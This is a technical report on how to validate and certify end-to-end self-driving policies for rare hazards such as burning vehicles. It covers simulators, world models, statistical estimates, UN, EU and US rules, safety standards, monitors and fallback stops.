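Track tests use real cameras, tyres and brakes, which avoids many doubts about simulator accuracy, but they are slow and usually replace the hazard with a prop. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes one such test, in which researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison moved a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart in front of a van. Across six trials, they varied the dummy's clothing, the weather and whether a parked vehicle hid the dummy. Even if a car stopped correctly in all six, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability would be about 39%.

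### Sensors and other road users

The newest simulators rebuild real scenes from recordings and render what the cameras would see along the path the policy chooses. NVIDIA's *Building Autonomous Vehicles That Reason with NVIDIA Alpamayo* describes one such open-source simulator, AlpaSim, which started with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, or five hours in total.

Reconstruction works best close to the recorded path. Waymo (2026) says that purely reconstructive methods break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original, because the cameras never recorded the missing views. Waymo is promoting an alternative, but this limitation follows directly from how reconstruction works. The limitation is serious for rare scenes, because a policy that makes a bad mistake is likely to leave the recorded path, where the images become less reliable.

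The other road users are harder to get right. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with 800 real traffic scenarios rebuilt at 15 intersections, they follow their recorded paths and don't react to the tested car. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), the same is true in one track of NVIDIA's AlpaSim challenge. *DriveE2E* defends this as preserving real behaviour, but the recorded behaviour was a response to the original driver. If that driver went past the burning vehicle and the policy correctly stops, the car behind may drive straight into it. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the AlpaSim challenge counts only at-fault incidents, which should excuse the policy in this case. But this scoring rule doesn't show whether a real driver would have stopped in time.

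Models that imitate human drivers can react, as in the highway test by O'Kelly and colleagues. But they learn mostly from ordinary traffic, so their reactions to a car that suddenly turns round are probably among the least reliable parts of the simulation.

### Matched real and simulated runs

A direct way to check a simulator is to repeat real drives in it and compare the results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Sim2Val* to use such pairs to improve estimates of real performance. Let $F_i$ be a measurement from real drive $i$, such as the smallest time to collision, and $G_i$ the same measurement from its simulated copy. With $n$ pairs and $k$ additional runs that exist only in simulation, the estimate of the real average is

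$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where $G'_j$ are the measurements from the additional runs and $\beta$ sets how much the simulator counts. The pairs correct the simulator's average error. If it always shows half a second too much time to collision, the excess appears in both sums and cancels out. This is a big advantage over importance sampling, which estimates the crash rate in the simulator, whether or not it matches the road.

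The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated results. With the best $\beta$, the variance of the estimate falls by the fraction

$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

With many simulated runs, a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results lowers the variance by about 81%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it by 25%. NVIDIA reports that AlpaSim lowered the variance of some real-world metrics by up to 83%. For the best metric, this implies a correlation of at least 0.91, and simulation would replace about five sixths of the real drives.

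This is good evidence that AlpaSim is realistic, at least for that metric. But the evidence concerns averages, and Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, note that rare extreme results are important but not their focus. The method is hard to extend to such results because if a policy fails on one drive in a million, 10,000 real drives will almost certainly contain no failure to compare with the simulation. A high correlation in ordinary traffic doesn't establish that the simulator would reproduce a rare failure.

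### Learned simulators

World models generate the sensor data themselves and can depict scenes that nobody has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data, and engineers can control it with driving commands, changes to the road layout or written instructions. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's demonstrations include an elephant, a tornado and a drive out of a fire. Wayve has developed generative driving models called GAIA. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes combining reconstructed scenes with world models that vary the weather, lighting and rare events in them.

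Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a fleet's own recordings learn from limited experience, and that Genie's training on a huge range of videos fills the gaps. This is plausible for how a fire looks. It is less clear for lidar, because Waymo had to train the model to convert what it learned from video into lidar data, and Waymo has few or no real lidar recordings of tornadoes to check the results against. Waymo's announcement doesn't compare simulated runs with real ones, and a video that looks convincing to a person may still differ from reality in ways that change what a policy does.

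### When the simulator shares the policy's gaps

If a policy and its simulator learn from the same kind of driving, a simulated test may miss the failures it is meant to find. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* comes closest to measuring this. Ordinary driving datasets contain hardly any collisions, because drivers nearly always avoid them. To test the effect of this gap, the researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents and gave each world model one frame from shortly before the collision, along with the path the camera car then took. They checked by eye whether the generated video contained a collision.

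When started from half a second before a real collision, the existing models Vista and GEM generated a collision in 9% and 12% of scenes, respectively. The researchers' own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, generated one in 86%.

All 100 scenes were selected because they ended in a collision, which accounts for some of the shortfall. A single frame doesn't show how fast another car is moving, so even an ideal model would sometimes predict a safe ending. But the most common error of both older models was to make the camera car deviate from the path they had been given, for instance by slowing down. Uncertainty about other drivers can't explain that, since the path was an input. This error is more direct evidence of a bias toward typical outcomes than TailWorld's simulated collisions were.

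If a simulator reproduced only 9% of a policy's crashes, a tester would underestimate its crash rate by a factor of 11. Importance sampling wouldn't correct this, because its weights adjust for how often a situation occurs, not for errors in simulating what happens next.

The comparison doesn't prove that the training data caused the difference, because the new model also has a training loss that emphasises other road users. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test in *ReSim*. They trained a world model with and without simulated driving from CARLA, where one of the two driving agents chose its steering and speed at random. They measured how far the generated videos strayed from the path the model had been told to follow. The error was 0.86 with the CARLA data and 1.18 without it, while real videos scored 0.58 because the measurement is imperfect. Adding unsafe driving to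 the training data therefore removed about half of the avoidable error. This test used ordinary driving, but for dangerous manoeuvres Yang and colleagues relied on people's preferences, which favoured their model over the others.

Training on accidents can cause the opposite error. The new model in the survivorship study generated false collisions in 8% of safe clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, though no model exceeded 1% on ordinary recordings from nuScenes. About 40% of the new model's training clips showed crashes before the researchers rebalanced them. Suppose one scene in 1,000 leads to a crash, and the model generates a crash in 86% of those scenes and 8% of the safe ones. About 99% of the crashes it generated would then be false, and the estimated crash rate would be about 80 times the true rate. Pairing its results with real drives, as in *Sim2Val*,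 would lower the variance of the crash-rate estimate by less than 1%.

The safe clips in this dataset also seem too easy, since they come from the beginning of accident videos, well before anything went wrong. A model that predicted a collision whenever another vehicle was very close could do well on both tests. Near misses, which look dangerous but end safely, would be a better check.

The van experiment comes closer to this. At each of 60 moments, the researchers used a world model to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model chose to brake every time, and Vista only 30% of the time. Before that, Vista correctly chose to drive on every time, while the new model braked too early in 10% of cases, all in the last frame before the dummy moved. These results are encouraging, but the 60 moments come from only six trials.

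These experiments measure where the simulator is wrong, but not whether a policy fails in the same scenes. To find out, researchers could train a policy and a world model on the same recordings, then stage rare scenes on a track and repeat them in the world model. Neither *ReSim* nor the survivorship study does this. If the policy's real failures were concentrated in the scenes that the world model got wrong, the simulated failure rate would be too low, even if the simulator were accurate on average. Using a world model trained on different data, as Waymo does with Genie, should reduce this overlap, but Waymo has not published figures on how much.

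## What certification of an end-to-end driving policy requires

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their new vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without federal approval. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not how well software drives. Some states, including California, also require permits. Most other large markets use type approval, in which a government authority examines and tests a design, then approves every vehicle built to it.

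An American developer therefore decides whether its policy handles burning vehicles well enough, and officials may disagree after something goes wrong. Under type approval, the developer has to persuade an official before the vehicle can be sold. The new rules still leave the developer much of the decision about what evidence is enough.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the broadest new rules in June 2026. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum put identical requirements into two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition.

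UN Regulation No. 185, the version of the rules under the 1958 agreement, is formally still a draft, though news reports called the rules "adopted". The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on July 30, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object within six months. The forum's officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027.

Both versions require a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, according to a summary of the proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows UN vehicle rules (*ADS*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria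 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The rules apply to end-to-end policies but contain little specific to them. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the problems such policies raise, discuss possible requirements and then amend the text. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's concerns as limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. The group's draft amendments are due by January 2029.

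The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The original text, which the Commission has since amended, covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety benchmark at the level of a careful and competent human driver, but much of the act depends on secondary legislation that the government planned to finish in 2027. China's delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that her country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

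The United States is furthest from a binding test of driving ability. On July 30, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), NHTSA announced that it was speeding up work on its first performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for them. A month earlier, the agency had withdrawn AV STEP, its proposed voluntary federal review programme (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and emergency responders, but the comment period runs until July 2027.

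US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, which in practice favours tests that any laboratory can repeat. Such tests work better for braking distances than for rare scenes. If NHTSA publishes a test with a particular burning van, developers can train on that van, and passing the test will then be little evidence of how the policy handles other fires.

### Numerical criteria

None of these rules appears to set a maximum failure rate for a rare scenario. The EU regulation comes closest, since it sets numbers for certain emergencies and one for overall risk.

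The emergency numbers define which collisions a car must avoid. When another vehicle cuts in, the car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is the car's maximum deceleration, $\rho$ is its reaction time and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, the regulation sets these at 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 m. The car must also avoid a visible pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h when it is driving at up to 60 km/h.

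These requirements are demanding and cover emergencies that a driver may rarely face, but each describes a familiar kind of event with a few measurable parameters. An authority can stage a cut-in at 60 km/h, for example. The regulation has no such formula for smoke, floodwater or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way, and it doesn't specify how many times the car must succeed.

A footnote gives an overall figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for market introduction, based on crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Demonstrating that rate with the zero-failure bound would take about 750 million miles without a death. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them.

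A car could meet this criterion even if it responded wrongly to every burning vehicle. Suppose it encounters one every 10 million miles, or every 400,000 hours at 25 mph. If it always drives past and kills someone in one of every 1,000 encounters, that adds $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, which is 2.5% of the total allowed.

Other parts of the EU text are stricter than the footnote. They require the car to handle all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in its operational design domain, and they define critical scenarios to include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. Developers also can't limit test parameters to values already recorded. But whether an event is foreseeable depends on whose driving one considers. At one burning vehicle per 10 million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 830 years, while a fleet that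 drives 5 million miles a week would meet one every two weeks. A regulator who wants rare scenes covered should therefore judge foreseeability by the fleet's mileage.

The UN rules also set a human benchmark, requiring an automated vehicle to at least match a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A proposal for the accompanying guidance treats this as a general comparison, lets manufacturers explain how they apply it and does not presume that any one method is better (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). In April 2026, the European Commission proposed removing references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes from the guidance on one type of fallback test. The new wording encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026), which leaves room for both strong and weak statistical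 arguments.

### What the technical standards ask for

Four technical standards give more detail on what a developer should do. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. If engineers know that their policy drives past burning vehicles, the scenario is known and hazardous, and they can change the policy and test it again. The same scenario is unknown and hazardous if nobody has thought of burning vehicles. The developer has to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable, and must itself define what is acceptable and defend that definition.

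Engineers can test known scenarios one by one. For unknown ones, ISO 21448 relies on methods such as long road tests and randomised simulation. A Good–Turing estimate of how often new types of scene still appear would fit well with these methods.

UL 4600 requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle and its operation. Koopman led the writing of its first version. The standard contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the developer must address, if only by explaining why an item doesn't apply. It also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal if a claim in the safety case were false. For the claim that the car stops for school buses, one indicator would be the number of stopped buses it passes per 1,000 encounters. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable rate for such indicators.

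Developers following ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for machine learning in road vehicles, derive safety requirements for the model, analyse how its outputs could be wrong and specify what the training and test data must contain. Two of the data properties the specification lists, representativeness and completeness, conflict for rare scenes. If scenes appear in a dataset as often as they do on the road, only about 0.03% of it will be unusual, which is too little to cover every kind of rare scene. If developers add more rare scenes, the dataset no longer matches the road, and the model's probabilities may need correcting.

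ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system. It is useful for end-to-end policies because it addresses the whole vehicle, including its fallback and its operation after release. Like the other three, it sets no maximum failure rate for rare scenes.

### Verification without modules

In a modular car, engineers can write a requirement for each part. For example, the perception module might have to report a fire from 100 m away in 99.9% of test images, and the planner might have to keep 20 m away from anything labelled "fire". Testing the planner doesn't require images, so engineers can run it on millions of made-up object lists and repeat any failure exactly. If the car drives too close to a real fire, they can tell from the logs whether the perception module failed to label the fire or the planner failed to keep its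 distance.

An end-to-end policy has no such boundary at which to set the requirement. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) describe the consequences for the Dutch approval authority RDW in *ADAS L2 developments*, where they discuss driver assistance, in which the driver remains responsible. They think end-to-end systems may not meet all current UN requirements, partly because engineers can't always hold these systems to specific limits and partly because traditional tests are hard to repeat. Even if a network always gives the same output for the same input, no two runs on a track produce identical camera images.

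Manufacturers of such systems can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. They have to explain which rules the technology can't meet and prove that it is at least as safe as the rules require. Gouweleeuw and Mostert's procedure includes an audit of the company, checks of its simulation tools, track tests, a driving exam on public roads and proof that the results are statistically meaningful. The exam can test ordinary driving, but if one mile in 3,000 is unusual, a 30-mile drive has only about a 1% chance of including an unusual mile.

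Modular verification was never complete, so losing the modules matters less than it might seem. Perception modules are usually learned too, and nobody can write a full specification of what a fire looks like. A planner that passes every test may still receive only "vehicle, stationary" from the perception module when the vehicle is on fire. In the interPlan benchmark, a planner with hand-written rules did well in ordinary traffic and badly in rare scenes, although engineers could inspect every rule.

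Having an end-to-end policy output objects or written reasons only partly restores the ability to check what its planning is based on. A modular car's planner has to use the object list, but an end-to-end policy may produce a correct list and base its path on something else. In tests of reasoning models, blocking the written reasoning hardly changed their driving scores. A safety case that relies on such outputs therefore has to show that changing them changes the path.

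### Independent monitors and rule-based limits

A monitor is a separate system that checks the policy's plan and can reject it. If the policy and the monitor each fail in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, they fail together in 1 of 1,000,000. If half of the monitor's failures instead occur in encounters where the policy also fails, they fail together in 1 of 2,000, which is 500 times as often, even though their individual failure rates are unchanged.

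The monitor's errors are least likely to be independent of the policy's in rare scenes. Two separately developed policies, Poutine and RAP, created new dangers in largely the same WOD-E2E scenes, and a monitor trained on the same recordings as the policy may have the same gaps. Different sensors and training data should help, but the developer still needs to measure how often the monitor catches the policy's errors in rare scenes. To show that it misses fewer than 10% of them, the monitor has to catch about 30 errors without missing any. If the policy fails in 1 of 100 encounters with burning vehicles, collecting 30 errors takes about 3,000 encounters.

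Developers can speed this up by deliberately feeding the monitor bad plans, such as the path an ordinary driver would take if there were no fire. This is an advantage of a separate monitor. The test is convincing only if the planted errors resemble the policy's own errors and the monitor has to detect the fire itself.

Rule-based limits are the easiest monitors to verify. A program can check whether a plan violates the cut-in formula, exceeds the speed limit or crosses another car's path. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has published a set of such rules for safe distances, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. These limits should prevent some collisions in rare scenes, because a fallen tree is an obstacle whether or not the policy's training data included one. But they depend on correct measurements and cover only the dangers written into them, so they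 would probably let a car drive past a burning van in a clear lane.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs could cover dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. An opinion article on Streetsblog, a transport news site, argues that regulators should ask for evidence that a robotaxi recognises situations outside its normal operation, takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene. These requirements would be useful, and NHTSA could test whether a robotaxi meets them without seeing its source code.

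Unusual scenes are so rare that even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of unusual miles and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. If one mile in 3,000 is unusual, it raises about 33 false alarms for every correct one. If the car stops at each alarm, it will stop needlessly about once every 100 miles. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3,300 ordinary miles.

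A developer can tolerate more false alarms if the car first responds by slowing down or asking a remote assistant for help, because these responses are less disruptive than stopping. The detector can still miss rare cases that look familiar. If the training data includes three burning vehicles, the detector may treat a fourth as familiar, although three examples were too few for the policy to learn what to do. A child in a yellow raincoat may not trigger the detector either, if every part of the image is common.

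The developer also has to test the whole sequence, from the first sight of the hazard to the car's final position, because a car can recognise a hazard and still respond wrongly. Waymo's cars identified stopped school buses and drove on, and the car in the April 2026 flood detected water and kept going. A test of the detector alone would have missed both failures.

### Whether stopping is safe

Most fallback plans end with the car stopping. The EU regulation requires it to stop in "the safest possible place", normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Braking at that rate from 100 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 96 m. If the policy recognises a burning van from 200 m away, the car can probably stop safely on the shoulder well short of it.

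Stopping is much less safe if the car recognises the danger late. The car may stop beside a fire, in rising water or in a motorway lane with fast traffic behind. Even if the passengers are safe, it may block a fire engine. Finding a better place to stop requires understanding the scene, which the policy has just failed to do. The strongest fallback would therefore use software and sensors separate from the policy's.

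Under the original EU text, a stopped car may leave only after the system or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. If the cause is a burning van, that could take an hour. An operator may, however, request that the car move to a nearby place at no more than 6 km/h, so travelling 50 m to make way for a fire engine would take at least 30 seconds. Moving the car this way depends on a working connection and a correct decision by the operator, so the regulation requires test scenarios in which remote support fails.

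The UN group has not settled what counts as a safe stop. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would require a car that has left its operational design domain to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Canada has suggested listing a lane, a shoulder and a parking spot as examples of where a car may stop. In July 2026, the group removed wording about the choice of stopping place from its draft guidance on failed stops. It agreed to return to cases where a stopped car's location contributes to a collision.

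A developer should therefore count unsafe stops as failures. Suppose the car recognises 90% of burning vehicles and stops for all of those, but 5% of the stops are in a dangerous place. It drives past in 10% of encounters and stops somewhere dangerous in another 4.5%, so its failure rate is 14.5%. If the developer counted only the encounters where the fallback didn't activate, the rate would be 10%.

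### Staged release and software updates

Staged release limits the harm that an undiscovered fault can do. Under Article 39, an end-to-end driver-assistance system first gets approval in one EU country, and the authority keeps monitoring it. In the United States, NHTSA has given the robotaxi company Zoox a temporary exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, with oversight that can change as the technology develops.

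A small first stage of deployment provides good evidence about common situations but little about rare ones. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 5 million miles. If cars meet one burning vehicle per 10 million miles on average, that fleet would have a 61% chance of meeting none. A fleet of 2,500 cars would meet about 12 in a year, and even if it handled all of them correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate with burning vehicles would be about 22%. Expanding the fleet because nothing has gone wrong is therefore reasonable for collisions at junctions, but for fires the developer also needs staged or simulated encounters.

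Updating a model can invalidate the results of an earlier validation stage. The EU regulation requires a software identification number and a managed update process, so investigators can find out which version was driving. Dutch officials have proposed an AI management system that would regulate how companies develop and change their models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would then not need to re-approve every model update. This would spare them a lot of repeated testing, but a well-run process can still produce a worse model, and retraining can change how an end-to-end policy behaves in any scene. The developer should at least run the old and new versions in the same rare scenes and investigate every case where the new one does worse.

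### Scale against structure

Developers who favour end-to-end policies, such as Tesla and Wayve, expect them to learn to handle rare scenes given enough data, computing power and model size. Some good evidence supports this view. Larger language models learned rarer tasks in controlled training, and what models learned from storms in one ocean carried over to similar storms in another. A learned policy can also use details that no engineer thought to include in an object list.

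Large customer fleets may record enough rare scenes of this kind that the supply of examples is no longer the main problem. If a car meets a burning vehicle once every 10 million miles, a million cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would meet about 1,200 a year. Because people are driving, many of the recordings also show a sensible human response, which a robotaxi's own recordings can't show.

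The same fleet would have about an 11% chance of recording a type of scene that occurs once per 100 billion miles. If there are many such types, as in Koopman's heavy tail, no fleet will be large enough to collect sufficient data on them all, unless the policy can learn to handle them from related scenes. Koopman wants developers to argue explicitly why the vehicle is safe and to track measurements that could prove the argument wrong, instead of relying on mileage alone.

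Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) argues that more data is "necessary, but not sufficient", because most of it shows ordinary driving. Mobileye uses end-to-end models as components of a larger system. Its Meteor tool looks for a recurring failure, proposes a cause and searches the recordings for similar scenes to test that explanation. Genario, another tool, generates variations of these scenes for training. The approach makes sense because it tries to find out which scenes a policy treats alike. But Meteor is designed to ignore combinations of conditions too unusual to recur, and Mobileye, which sells the kind of system it recommends, gives no failure rates from before and after using the tools.

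Waymo combines large-scale learning with a separate check on the model's plans. Its safety case approach, published in 2023, covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. It requires several kinds of evidence for each release instead of one overall score. Waymo's crash record supports the approach as a whole, but doesn't show how much the separate check contributes. Waymo's recalls show that a system with this structure can still fail in unusual scenes.

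Developers of end-to-end policies still test and monitor them, and Mobileye and Waymo rely heavily on learned models, so the two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. They disagree mainly about whether good results from the whole system are enough, or whether a developer must also show that a separate part will catch the policy's errors. Results should be enough for common situations, which a fleet can encounter thousands of times on the same software. Few fleets can collect that many encounters with something as rare as a burning vehicle, so the developer needs additional evidence. A monitor can provide it only if the developer shows that the monitor's failures are sufficiently independent of the policy's. Neither side has published the per-encounter failure rates needed to compare the two approaches in rare scenes.

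### Claims and the evidence for them

The monitoring claim, one of at least six that a safety case for rare scenes needs, is easy to underestimate. The EU regulation lists the events that a car must record, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and fallback stops. A car that confidently drives past a fire triggers none of these. The European Commission's research on early warning signs has a similar limit. In a large set of recorded human driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that distance can be normal while a car passes a burning van in the next lane.

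In the last column, "rule" means a regulation or technical standard calls for this kind of evidence. "Inference" means the requirement follows from the statistics and experiments, but none of the rules described here sets it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenario coverage:** the tests include the rare scenes that the fleet can expect to meet | A list of scenes drawn from the operational design domain, driving logs and expert analysis, plus an estimate of how often new types still appear | New types keep appearing at a high rate, or a fix for one scene fails in a similar one | Rule for the list (EU regulation, ISO 21448); inference for the estimate |
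| **Failure rate per encounter:** the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters of a given type | About 3,000 independent encounters without a failure on one software version, or a justified prior and fewer encounters | A failure during the test, or encounters that repeat the same few sites | Inference |
| **Simulator validity:** the policy fails in simulation where it would fail on the road | Matched real and simulated runs, including staged rare scenes in which the policy fails | A real failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce | Rule for showing that the simulator is credible (UN and EU); inference for matching failures |
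| **Fallback:** the car recognises that it needs help and stops somewhere safe | Tests of the whole sequence that count missed hazards, needless stops and dangerous stopping places | The monitor misses the same scenes as the policy, or a stopped car blocks responders | Rule for a safe stop (EU regulation); inference for the independence test and the counts |
| **Behaviour after updates:** the new version is no worse in any important rare scene | Closed-loop runs of both versions in the same scenes, with new tests wherever their behaviour differs | The new version fails in a scene that the old one handled | Rule for managing and identifying updates (EU regulation); inference for the comparison by scene |
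| **Monitoring in service:** the developer will notice failures that don't end in a crash | Counts of encounters as well as failures, checked against reports from police, fire crews and schools | Outsiders report failures that the developer's monitoring missed | Rule for monitoring and reporting (UN, EU, UL 4600); inference for counting encounters and checking outside reports |
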